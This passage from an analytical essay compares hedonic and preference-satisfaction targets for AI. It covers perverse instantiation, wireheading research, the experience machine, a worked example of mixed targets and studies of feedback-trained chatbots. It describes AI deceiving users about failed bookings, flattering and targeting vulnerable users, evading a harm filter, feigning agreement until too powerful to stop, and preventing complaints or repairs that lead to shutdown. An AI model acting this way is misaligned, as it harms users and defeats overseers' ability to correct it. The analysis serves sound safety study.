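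Yudkowsky replied that an AI could distinguish a molecular smiley from a human face and still value the smiley. Photographs of smiling and frowning people include nothing like a molecular smiley, so training on them doesn't determine whether the value the AI learns covers one. He added that even a detector that agreed with Hibbard about every facial expression wouldn't be enough, because once the AI was powerful, it could wire real human faces into permanent smiles.

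A better detector might rule that out too, for instance by checking the brain for signs of real happiness. But each such improvement only moves the AI's best option back along the chain, from mannequins to frozen faces to drugged people. Even with a perfect detector, and therefore no proxy failure, the AI still has an incentive to produce happiness in whatever way takes the least effort.

### Happiness with nothing behind it

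In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *perverse instantiation* for cases where an AI achieves its stated goal in a way that its programmers didn't foresee and wouldn't want. John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, goes through Bostrom's examples of programmers revising a goal to prevent this. The programmers tell the AI to make people smile, and it paralyses people's facial muscles into a beaming smile. They forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains and leaves them on a permanent "bliss loop".

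Bostrom's term covers cases where an AI satisfies only a proxy for its target as well as cases where it achieves the target itself. Paralysing people's faces need not make them feel any better, whereas the electrodes, if they work, do make people happy. Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, compare the two examples and partly blame a badly chosen goal for both. They suggest a broader measure of well-being, such as one from psychology that combines positive emotions, engagement, relationships, meaning and achievement. A person on a bliss loop would presumably score well on positive emotions but badly on nearly everything else.

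That seems right, but the fix abandons the hedonic target, since the new measure is much closer to an objective list. Aliman and Kester acknowledge that it doesn't stop all gaming either. An AI with the goal of making everyone flourish could secretly commit genocide until the only people left were a few who flourished and knew nothing about it. Aliman and Kester would therefore also count how the people who set the goal react to everything that happens, including the AI's methods, so that their horror at the genocide counts against it.

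Bostrom grants that a very intelligent AI might understand what its programmers had in mind. But its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant, so their meaning matters to it only as useful information. It might even pretend to share their understanding until it was too powerful for them to stop. Danaher is wary of how much this last step assumes, and he mentions critics, including Richard Loosemore, who think the whole problem belongs to one style of AI design that nobody has to follow. The critics may be right about design, but an AI that avoided using electrodes because it aimed at what its programmers meant would no longer have a hedonic target.

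Hibbard eventually accepted much of the objection, conceding in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that his original proposal "may cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". In one illustration, an AI earns its reward by doing useful work for a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward arrives whether it helps or not. The concession leaves open whether the person would feel happy or only look happy, but an AI rewarded for expressions would receive the same reward either way. Hibbard proposes to fix this by judging the future by the values people held beforehand.

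An AI that can produce happiness directly in human brains may find that other matter could produce it more efficiently. Bostrom calls matter that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second *hedonium*. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains that our brains fall far short of that standard, so a superintelligent AI acting on hedonistic utilitarianism would have strong reasons to turn us into something more efficient. Bostrom imagines it building digital minds without any faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps omitting memory and sensory perception. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) gives a similar example, in which an AI asked to maximise happiness in the world destroys all life on earth and runs fast computer simulations of happy thoughts. In these cases the AI produces the feeling without the event,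 the perception, the appraisal or Ann herself.

Nobody knows whether such a system would feel anything. If it didn't, the AI would have repeated the mannequin mistake on a much larger scale. But if the system did feel pleasure, a consistent hedonist would have trouble saying what was wrong with the outcome. As a compromise, Bostrom suggests keeping the Milky Way for ourselves and using the other hundred billion galaxies to produce pleasure.

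### Electrodes in rats and people

Bostrom's example of electrodes has a precedent in experiments on rats. In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University implanted electrodes in rats' brains and found that the animals preferred to return to the place where they had received a current to the septal area. They then gave rats a lever that delivered short pulses of stimulation, and the rats learned to press it. Olds and Milner published the results in 1954.

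Later experiments measured how hard rats will work for the current. Rats with an electrode in the lateral hypothalamus press the lever several thousand times an hour for days. They cross electrified grids to reach it, and put up with stronger shocks than they will for food. When food and stimulation are both available for only a limited time each day, rats will give up food to the point of starvation. In a 48-hour test, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus pressed until exhausted and showed no sign of having had enough, while those with electrodes in the telencephalon (roughly, the cerebrum) slowed sharply after four to eight hours.

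The lack of satiety matters as much to an optimiser as the strength of the effect. A rat stops eating when it is full, so food can add only so much to $H$ in a day. If stimulation kept feeling good, $H$ would keep growing for as long as the current was on.

The evidence from humans comes from a handful of patients. Robert Heath, a psychiatrist in New Orleans, gave a man he called B-19 a device for stimulating his own brain. Heath reported in 1972 that the man described "feelings of pleasure, alertness, and warmth" and pleaded to use the device a few more times whenever staff took it away. The experiment was part of an attempt to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual, and ethicists have since condemned early work of this kind. The evidence is also one patient's testimony, recorded by the doctor treating him.

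Portenoy and others (1986) described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus, which doctors had implanted to relieve chronic pain. She could turn on the current at home and found that it also produced erotic sensations. She came to spend entire days stimulating herself, neglecting her family and her personal hygiene, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

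Synofzik and others (2012) reported a less alarming case, of a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety who had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. As the doctors raised the voltage in steps, he rated himself happier, until the feeling became too much for him at the top of the range. He later asked for a setting somewhat higher than his treatment required, just to feel happier, and the doctors declined.

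### Wanting and liking

A rat that presses a lever thousands of times an hour clearly wants something, but it may not be enjoying itself. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has done much to show that wanting and liking are separate. He uses *wanting* to mean the pull that a reward exerts on behaviour, and *liking* to mean the pleasure of getting it.

Berridge measures liking in animals by studying their faces. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve beside it. But they lick their lips just as they did before when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths, so they still like sugar even though they no longer want it.

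In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein applied this test to brain stimulation, using rats that ate eagerly whenever a current reached the lateral hypothalamus. If the current worked by making food more pleasant, the rats should have licked their lips more while it was on. They didn't, and if anything they showed more signs of disgust.

This fits an older finding that animals which work to switch stimulation on will often also work to switch it off. The woman who begged her family to hide her stimulator sounds more like an addict than someone enjoying herself, and Berridge has suggested reading B-19's case in a similar way. B-19's pleading shows how much he wanted the current, and little about how it felt. But he did speak of pleasure, and the man with the adjustable voltage rated his own happiness. We shouldn't dismiss their reports just because they don't fit the results from rats.

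So the evidence that stimulation can take over behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that it makes anyone happy. If Bostrom's electrodes produced craving without pleasure, an AI that measured feelings correctly would have no reason to use them. An AI that inferred feelings from behaviour might use them anyway, because it could mistake constant button-pressing for happiness. This would be a proxy failure, as with the mannequins, but a real person would suffer the craving.

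Direct intervention could probably increase pleasure itself. Berridge's group has found small areas in the rat brain, about a cubic millimetre each, where injecting opioid drugs makes rats lick their lips more in response to the same sugar. The injections amplify pleasure that the sugar has started, which is far from creating intense pleasure from nothing. But an AI could raise its score a good deal by amplification alone.

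### The experience machine

Suppose the AI finds the right spot and people really do feel marvellous. Nozick used his experience machine to argue that this still isn't enough. If experience were all that mattered to us, we would have no reason to refuse a machine that offered better experiences than ordinary life. Nozick gives three reasons to refuse it, and concludes that something besides experience matters. First, we want to accomplish things, such as writing a novel, and not merely feel as if we had. Second, we care about our own character, and he thinks that someone floating in a tank isn't courageous, kind or witty, or any sort of person at all. Third, the machine would limit us to a man-made reality, without contact with anything deeper.

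However, what matters to us may differ from what is good for us. A mother might refuse the machine because her children need her, even if she doesn't think she would be worse off inside. Nozick's argument supports a conclusion about welfare only if life in the machine is worse *for the person living it*, which a hedonist denies. Still, many people feel sorry for the man who believes he is writing a great novel, and their pity is hard to explain if his life is going as well as he thinks.

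A bliss loop is a more extreme case than the experience machine. The machine replaces what its user perceives but leaves the link between perception and feeling intact, since the user still sees what look like friends and achievements and is happy about them. A bliss loop produces the happiness directly, so the person has nothing to be happy about, real or simulated.

Nozick assumed, without testing it, that people would refuse to plug in. Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and to choose whether to disconnect. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 13% of those told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison and half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

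De Brigard attributes these answers to *status quo bias*, a tendency to prefer whatever situation one is already in. If contact with reality outweighed everything else, even the prisoners should have wanted to get out. One would also expect most people to choose Monaco if only the quality of experience counted, but half of that group stayed with the life they knew.

Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, wrote a version with the same purpose. You wake in a white room in the year 2659, and a woman explains that the life you remember is a programme you selected some forty years ago. You chose to continue at three earlier interruptions. If you choose to continue again, your friends, family and projects will be there, and you won't remember the interruption. Greene thinks a reader who would go back into this machine but would never enter Nozick's is showing status quo bias.

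That may not be the whole explanation. Someone inside the machine would lose their friends and projects there by leaving, just as someone outside would lose theirs by entering. Wanting to keep them isn't obviously a bias. It could be exactly the kind of attachment Nozick had in mind, even though the friends inside the machine don't exist.

De Brigard's samples are also small. If his three groups were equal in size, 54% is 13 students out of 24 and 50% is 12, so the group that was told nothing and the Monaco group differ by one student. The margin of error on either figure is about 20 percentage points each way. But the prisoner group's 3 out of 24 is too far below 13 to be put down to chance. The study therefore gives decent evidence that people will accept an unreal life to avoid a dreadful one, but little evidence of how many would choose reality when the two lives are equally pleasant.

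Other researchers have changed the machine instead. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2017) found that 29% of people would choose the classic machine, but 53% would take a pill that improved their experiences, and 89% would take one that improved their abilities. Some of the reluctance is evidently about the machine's tank and wires. The ability pill's popularity suggests that people also want to be able to do things, though they may have expected greater ability to make them happier too. Kelly Inglis (2021) asked about a universal machine that gives everybody pure pleasure with no simulated world. Of all these scenarios, this is the closest to what a successful hedonic optimiser would bring about, and only 5.3% of respondents thought it would be a good future.

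Surveys can test Nozick's claim about what people want. They show he was right that most people want something besides pleasure, though he probably overestimated how firmly they want it. Surveys can't establish that people would be worse off in his experience machine, because respondents may be mistaken about what is good for them, or may worry about things the thought experiment tells them to set aside, such as the machine breaking down. But a designer may only need to know what people want. If only one person in twenty likes the idea of universal bliss, most designers would probably reject it too, whether or not their reasons are good.

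Some hedonists accept the conclusion that Nozick thought absurd. David Pearce's *The Hedonistic Imperative* treats value as a kind of experience that biology can maximise. People already spend much of their time pursuing happiness, often without success, and Pearce argues that engineering would achieve it "with unique efficiency and success". On this view, an AI that acts directly on the brain has found a better method. *Wirehead Hedonism* adds that engineered lives needn't be selfish or monotonous. Safe drugs modelled on MDMA might increase empathy, and drugs that act on dopamine increase motivation as well as euphoria, so the future might be more diverse than the present. This is speculation about drugs nobody has made, but it does answer the objection that people would just lie contentedly in tanks.

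Hedonists can still object to much of what a hedonic optimiser might do. Mannequins, frozen smiles and craving without pleasure all fail by hedonists' own standard. Hedonists can also object to forcing bliss on people who refuse it, but they need a reason other than those people's welfare, because on the hedonist view refusing bliss makes their lives go worse.

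## The two routes compared, alone and in a mixed target

To prevent both preference shaping and direct hedonic intervention, a designer might score feelings and preferences together, hoping that each half of the target would block the worst ways of gaming the other. A small example shows when this works.

### Four options for a novelist

Clara wants to finish a novel. An AI can help her write, change her so that she wants only what she already has, stimulate pleasure in her brain against her wishes, or give her a drug that she comes to crave and also enjoys (Parfit's drug gave no pleasure). In the table, H is how good she feels and P is how far her preferences are satisfied, counting those she has after the AI acts. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

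| Option | H | P | Average of H and P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help her write | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Make her want only what she has | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Stimulate pleasure against her wishes | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Supply the drug | 9 | 10 | 9.5 |

Writing a novel is often miserable, so helping Clara write hers scores a 6 for pleasure, and finishing it still leaves some of her other wants unmet. If the AI gets her to want only what she already has, all her wants are met, but she isn't especially cheerful. Under stimulation she feels wonderful, but she still wants to write the novel and wants the current turned off. The drug replaces her other wants with a craving that the AI always satisfies.

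An AI with a hedonic target would choose stimulation. Under a preference target, the altered want and the drug tie at 10, and the AI would presumably choose whichever took fewer resources. Helping comes third under both targets. A mixed target still looks promising, because stimulation scores highest on pleasure but lowest on preference, while the altered want scores lowest on pleasure and ties for highest on preference.

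### What a mixture can prevent

Let $w$ be the weight on pleasure, between 0 and 1, so that the mixed score is $wH+(1-w)P$. The four options then score:

- helping: $8-2w$
- the altered want: $10-5w$
- stimulation: $2+8w$
- the drug: $10-w$

The drug beats helping Clara write her novel at every weight $w$, so helping never wins. The drug also beats the altered want when $w$ is above 0. It beats stimulation when $10-w>2+8w$, which means $w<8/9$, and above that point stimulation wins.

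This last result holds for any choice of weights, because the drug scores higher than helping on both measures. It also holds for any other formula that gives a higher total whenever both scores go up. Mixing can only penalise an option that does badly on one of the scores.

Without the drug, the two halves of the target check each other to some extent. Helping beats stimulation when $w$ is below 0.6 and beats the altered want when $w$ is above 2/3. Those ranges don't overlap, so helping never wins, but it comes close. At $w=8/13$, where the altered want and stimulation tie, they score about 6.9 and helping scores about 6.8. If Clara enjoyed the writing a little more, so that helping scored 7 for pleasure, it would win for every weight between 1/2 and 2/3. Helping would also win if each option were scored by its lower number, with 6 against 5 for the altered want and 2 for stimulation. The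 hope that the two halves will check each other is therefore reasonable when the AI's only alternatives sacrifice pleasure or preferences, but the drug scores at least 9 on both, so it beats helping even by the lower number.

It is hard to say how often an AI would find an option like the drug. But Clara's feelings and wants both depend on her brain, so an AI that can act on her brain has a fair chance of finding a change that raises both.

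### Armstrong's mixture and Tomasik's hybrid

*Very different very adequate outcomes*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, discusses a mixture of this kind. He writes the weight on preferences as $q$, which is $1-w$ here. With $q$ at 5%, he expects people to be generally happy and to get what they want when it doesn't make them unhappy. With $q$ at 95%, he expects them to get whatever they want unless it makes them hugely miserable. These futures could be very different, but Armstrong thinks neither would be really bad. He worries only about the extremes. With $q$ near 0, people are happy but no longer matter as agents, and with $q$ near 1, they might get everything they choose and still be miserable, as in some forms of depression.

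Armstrong calls the outcomes in the middle adequate, meaning that they avoid disaster and are clearly better than maximising some random objective. He doesn't claim that the mixture would make an AI choose the kind of help its designers had in mind. In a footnote he sets aside cases where pleasure and preferences can be maximised together, for instance by an effective happy pill that leaves people free to follow all their preferences, and considers only cases with a real trade-off. Clara's drug involves no such trade-off. It also differs from the happy pill because it raises P by replacing her preferences, and Armstrong doesn't discuss an AI that does that. If he means the preferences people have before the AI acts, the drug would score much worse, but the target would no longer be the one in the table.

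A commenter asked why a weight of 5% should count as safe if a weight of 0 is a disaster. Armstrong agreed that his argument was too vague on this, and replied that human preferences are too underdefined for there to be a true value of $q$. Clara's case supports the commenter's objection, because the AI switches to stimulation once $q$ falls below 1/9, or about 11%. Weights at the lower end of Armstrong's range therefore produce the outcome he wanted to avoid.

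The 11% depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Another commenter pointed out that doubling one of the two scores doubles its influence, so the weights are meaningless until someone decides how to measure pleasure against preference. A third noted that humans can suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest an evolutionary reason for this. A few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating affects its reproductive success as much per second.

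Suppose the worst agony is $-90$ on Clara's pleasure scale, and a designer maps the whole range from $-90$ to 10 onto a new scale from 0 to 10. Stimulation still scores 10, but the drug now scores 9.9, helping 9.6 and the altered want 9.5. The pleasure half of the target now hardly distinguishes between the four, and stimulation wins only when $w$ is above about 0.988. The commenter worried that an AI using such a scale might leave people in constant low-grade unhappiness, since relieving it would barely change the score.

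Tomasik combines pleasure and preference in a different way. He compares the brain to an electorate, in which groups of neurons vote for different actions and the larger coalition decides what the person does. If 55% of the votes are for staying up to answer a comment and 45% are for going to bed, the person weakly prefers to stay up. It usually makes no difference whether one counts the individual votes or only the result. But in an artificial mind, a fault might reverse the signal between the part that feels and the part that acts, so that the mind seeks out its own suffering. Tomasik would then rely mainly on the feeling part's preferences. For reasons like this, his hybrid view gives extra weight to the brain's hedonic systems.

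Tomasik offers this as a moral theory about which wants matter, not as a safeguard against an optimiser. It gives Clara little protection, because the case for stimulating her gets stronger if her hedonic systems count for more than her stated refusal. Tomasik calls this danger "neural authoritarianism". In his example, someone refuses a kick in the knee even though their neurons would, on the whole, accept it in return for a trip to an amusement park. He is inclined to respect the refusal, partly because whoever overrules people's accounts of themselves may know less about them than they do, and partly because such power invites abuse. Once Clara is taking the drug, there is no refusal to respect, because her stated preference agrees with her hedonic systems.

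### What an overseer could notice and undo

Suppose an overseer who can stop the AI visits Clara a year later. If the AI has been stimulating her, she will complain, unless the current has left her uninterested in talking. If it changed her wants or gave her the drug, she will have nothing to complain about. An overseer who relies on complaints will therefore stop the stimulation but miss the other two interventions. This also gives an AI with a hedonic target a new reason to choose the drug. Clara's consent adds nothing to H, but if complaints lead to a shutdown, the AI gains by preventing them, and in her case choosing the drug reduces pleasure by only one point.

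Stimulation would probably be the easiest to detect physically, since it requires equipment in or near Clara's head. A drug might show up in a blood test. A changed want might leave nothing unusual for a doctor to find. The overseer would need a record of what Clara wanted a year ago, and even that would show only that she had changed her mind, which people often do about novels. Logs of her conversations with the AI would help if that was how the AI had persuaded her.

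The routes also need different amounts of upkeep. As Tomasik notes, a feeling counts only while someone is having it, so the AI must keep supplying the current or the drug for as long as it wants the score. A satisfied preference may need no attention at all. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. That want would stay satisfied for billions of years, so if the AI gave it to Clara, it could leave her alone for the rest of her life. If the AI instead made her want only what she has, her satisfaction would be less secure, because she could lose her house or her friends. The AI would have to protect them, or change her wants again if she lost them.

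Because stimulation needs upkeep, the overseer can end it by cutting off the current. The feeling then stops, and Clara presumably still wants to write her novel, although the case of the woman with the electrode in her thalamus shows that stimulation can leave a craving behind. The altered want is harder to undo. The overseer would have to restore an unsatisfied desire that Clara doesn't miss, perhaps against her present wishes, which is uncomfortably close to what the AI did to her. Restoring it would also lower the preference score, so an AI with a preference target would have a reason to prevent the repair. Withdrawing the drug is worse in this respect, because it would lower both scores by frustrating her craving and ending her enjoyment. How completely a person would recover from any of these is a medical question, and the invented numbers can't be used to predict it.

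Human pleasure seems to be limited at any given moment. Shulman and Bostrom point out that boredom and tolerance reduce the pleasure we get from almost anything we repeat. An AI with a hedonic target therefore has a reason to bypass these mechanisms, or to build minds that lack them.

A preference score has no such limit if the AI can keep implanting wants for whatever is already true, as Zinke's machine does. The wants people already have are also hard to add up. Someone might refuse one second of torture even in return for eternal bliss, which at face value is an infinitely strong preference. Tomasik would treat it as finite but extremely strong. It also isn't clear how to count the countless "passive" preferences that people never think about, such as not wanting an elephant to hold them upside down by its trunk.

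A designer can impose a limit by putting each person's preferences on a fixed scale, as in Clara's table. Comparing people requires some such rule anyway, because the standard mathematical treatment of preferences, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, defines their strength only relative to the same agent's other preferences. It can't establish whether Clara wants something more than Bob does. Shulman and Bostrom object that rules giving every agent an equal say may count a digital thermostat as heavily as a person. For Clara, the fixed scale stops an implanted craving from scoring more than 10, but the craving can still score 10, while helping her scores only 8.

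### If pleasure is a kind of wanting

The comparison so far has treated feeling and wanting as separate, but some philosophers define pleasure in terms of desire. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) argues that being pleased that something is true means wanting it to be true for its own sake and believing that it is. He concludes that the best version of hedonism and the best desire theory are the same theory. On this theory, a person's welfare is the total strength of the desires they believe are satisfied, minus the total strength of those they believe are frustrated.

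This would close most of the gap between Clara's two scores under stimulation. Suppose she wants the sensation for its own sake with strength 10, and wants to have finished her novel and to be left alone with strength 4 each. She believes that only the first desire is satisfied, so her pleasure score and her preference score are both $10-4-4=2$. The AI can raise both scores by weakening her other two desires, which is preference shaping. Stimulation alone is no longer a shortcut, and the AI has to make it much more like the drug.

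The AI could also lie. Only belief matters on Heathwood's theory, so convincing Clara that she has finished the novel would add as much to her welfare as finishing it. The lie wouldn't work on the preference target in the table, because that depends on whether the book exists. Heathwood suspects that the many people who think a deceived life is worse are judging its dignity or achievement rather than its welfare, but he says that anyone who disagrees can add a requirement of truth to both hedonism and the desire theory.

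Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, proposes that a bodily sensation is pleasant only if the person feeling it wants, for its own sake, to be feeling it at that moment. By "wants" he means something like a mental thumbs-up, which differs from the pull on behaviour that Berridge separates from liking. Having wanted the sensation beforehand is not enough. Heathwood craved a sugary cereal he had loved as a child, but he hated the first mouthful and lost the desire at once, so he got no pleasure from it.

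On this account, Clara can object to having an electrode in her head and still enjoy the result, as long as she favours the sensation itself. If she doesn't, the current isn't producing pleasure, and an accurate H would be low. An AI might also make almost any sensation pleasant by changing her attitude to it. For example, Heathwood enjoys the burn of a vindaloo that his mother finds painful. So the AI could get Clara to want, for its own sake, some sensation she already has all day, instead of searching her brain for the right spot to stimulate.

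Heathwood has to say that sensations are pleasant because we want them, though it seems more natural to say that we want them because they are pleasant. He accepts this because he sees no better explanation of what a massage, a beer and the smell of fresh bread have in common. If the more natural view is right, giving Clara a want wouldn't by itself give her any pleasure, and the two routes would remain separate.

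The philosopher Fred Feldman, in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), bases pleasure on an attitude that he doesn't reduce to desire. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What Is This Thing Called Happiness?*, Tom takes pleasure in the fact that he lives in Massachusetts, though he may have no special sensation when he thinks of it. For Feldman, a sensation counts as a pleasure when the person takes pleasure in having it. His counterexample to the desire account is a researcher who studies dizziness, comes to want it for its own sake and still doesn't find it pleasant. Heathwood replies that if the researcher is really attracted to the feeling itself, he likes it, and that most of us doubt this only because we couldn't enjoy being dizzy ourselves.

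If Feldman is right, an AI with a hedonic target would try to make Clara intensely pleased about things that are already true. This is very close to making her want what she has. A designer could discourage it by discounting pleasure in unworthy objects, as some versions of hedonism that Feldman constructs do. But the designer would then need a standard of worth that doesn't come from how Clara feels, and the reviewer of *Pleasure and the Good Life* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* complains that such adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea.

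The reviewer also doubts that pleasure always has an object. People can be in a good mood about nothing in particular, and psychologists regard a person's usual mood as a large part of how well they feel. *The Nature of Pleasure* (2007) adds that pleasure without any feel is implausible. *Pleasure and Desire*, a newer account, treats pleasure as the brain's representation of adaptive value, which is roughly how good something is for the organism. If pleasure is a mood or such a representation, an AI could lift Clara's mood or falsify the representation without first changing what she wants, so direct hedonic intervention would remain a separate route.

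I think the objection from moods is the strongest of these, because a drug that made Clara cheerful would surely raise her pleasure even if she wasn't pleased *about* anything.

### Replacing people

Wei Dai's AI could raise its score by killing everyone and creating people who are easier to please, and Bostrom's hedonium is the hedonic counterpart. Both are possible because a target that adds up welfare across whoever exists doesn't require Clara, or anyone else alive now, to be among them.

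Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the problem to an objection that Dale Jamieson described in 1984. According to this objection, a utilitarian can't complain if someone painlessly kills everyone now alive, so long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived take their place. In Knutsson's version, someone kills all sentient beings on Earth and replaces them with others, such as brains in vats or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be greater. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing would be right even if the improvement were very slight and the original world were already a paradise.

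Digital minds would make the improvement large. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life. Under a preference target, the AI could give these minds wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as wanting somebody to press a particular red button at least once. A mixed target offers no obvious protection, because the AI could build minds that score highly on both pleasure and preference satisfaction. Shulman and Bostrom think it could also make these minds feel joy and approve of their own wants, so counting only preferences that come with joy and approval wouldn't rule them out.

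The two targets treat the killing itself differently. A painless, unexpected death lowers the hedonic score only by the pleasure the victim would have had. Most people also want to go on living, and Tomasik notes that this makes sense of Peter Singer's view that killing people wrongs them even if they never find out. A preference target can count that frustrated preference if it keeps counting people's preferences after they die, but enough new beings with satisfied preferences will still outweigh it.

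One response is to give no credit for creating satisfied preferences. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Christoph Fehige, who holds that we are obliged to make preferrers satisfied but not to make satisfied preferrers. An AI following that rule would gain nothing by manufacturing minds that want fourteen stars. But if only frustration affects the score, a world with nobody in it scores perfectly from then on. Knutsson discusses the parallel objection to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. The objection is that this view seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone, even in a paradise with some mild suffering.

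Utilitarians often answer smaller examples of this kind by saying that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life. That is a fair point about people with ordinary powers, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could carry out the replacement. Adding other values to the target may not be enough either. Knutsson imagines a theory that values both beauty and well-being and also requires courage. Under that theory, it could still be right to replace the world with a happier and more beautiful one, if someone could do so courageously.

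Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, has written warmly of humans stepping down to be replaced by wiser and happier beings, and imagines a sky in which every twinkling light is a blissful robot. Knutsson thinks Tännsjö may have a peaceful, gradual handover in mind, which would avoid the killing.

A gradual handover could also happen inside one person. Shulman and Bostrom warn that radical changes to a human mind risk destroying personal identity. If an AI replaced all of Clara's wants, one at a time, it might have replaced Clara as well, and a rule against killing would give it no clear stopping point.

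## What trained AI systems have done to preferences and moods

The best evidence on how AI changes preferences and moods comes from systems that had no welfare target. Some worked towards a stand-in for welfare, such as a thumbs-up from the user or more time spent in an app, and researchers set the behaviour of others by hand. This limits what the evidence can establish about systems that do have a welfare target. For instance, a system scored on thumbs-ups can gain by lying about a flight booking, but it would have no reason to lie if it were scored on preference satisfaction and the scoring checked whether the booking existed.

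The studies can still test whether human feedback gives a system an incentive to influence people, and whether talking to a system changes what people want or how they feel. An AI would need both this incentive and this ability before it could do much gaming, but most studies test only one of them.

### Learning to please whoever gives the ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that had earned a thumbs-up and away from those that had earned a thumbs-down. The model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the conversations at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few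 rounds and then became more extreme.

Much of what trained AI systems have done is flatter users. In therapy-style conversations, simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone gave a thumbs-up when a model encouraged them, so it learned to do that. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. This isn't preference shaping, because the users already had these desires and opinions.

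Another set of users asked about decisions they hadn't yet made, such as whether to try smoking for the first time. In the simulation, anyone who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic, but it is closer to preference shaping because the model gained by influencing what an undecided person chose to do.

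In the most instructive case, a user asks the model to book a flight, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see the failure. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that it had made the booking. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Asking this is preference shaping on a very small scale, because if the user loses interest in the trip, the failed booking no longer frustrates anything they want.

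The researchers then used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. Blocking the lies had encouraged preference shaping. Zinke's rule allows changing preferences only where satisfying them is impossible. Read literally, it might even permit this, since the model had no way to make the booking. But the user could have booked elsewhere if the model had told the truth.

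The model also learned to treat users differently. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model identified them from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the test scores.

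All this is evidence of an incentive, but it can't show an effect on real people because none were involved. It also dates from 2024 and concerns small models, although the same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The models were looking only one or two exchanges ahead, and attempts to train over as many as ten were too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The short horizon didn't protect users here because the influence was rewarded immediately, which is also why a short horizon doesn't prevent clickbait.

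### How real users rate advice about what to value

The simulated users were based on a guess that some real people reward replies that are bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at the ratings that real people gave to Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They focused on conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, adopt values that aren't really theirs, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

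The second of these is relevant to preference shaping. In the researchers' example, someone who cares about a forest talks to an AI about a plan to clear it and comes away feeling that economic needs should come first, without having learned anything false about the forest. Such a change is hard to spot in a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For values, they measured how far the user handed moral judgement over to the AI, on a scale from none to severe. A language model rated the conversations, and on a test set more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

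Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 had severe potential for value distortion. Personal subjects were riskier, with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle having at least moderate potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions. People who let Claude make moral judgements for them had nearly always asked for a verdict ("am I wrong?") and rarely argued with it. Claude would call a partner toxic or manipulative, or tell the user to leave, without asking what the user cared about in a relationship.

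The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, for actions in 0.018%, and for values in none. The last result is weak evidence that no values changed, because the method relied on signs within the same conversation, such as an expression of regret. Someone whose values had changed smoothly would have nothing to regret, just as Clara wouldn't complain to the overseer about a want that the AI had successfully replaced.

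To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average in all three categories. Ratings were also above average when people had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted or judged against their own values. However, the researchers often identified those last cases by the users' regret.

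When users rate an AI in real time, someone who has just adopted a conspiracy theory is pleased with the AI that confirmed it and rates it accordingly. But the users who give ratings are self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. They may also like having someone to defer to.

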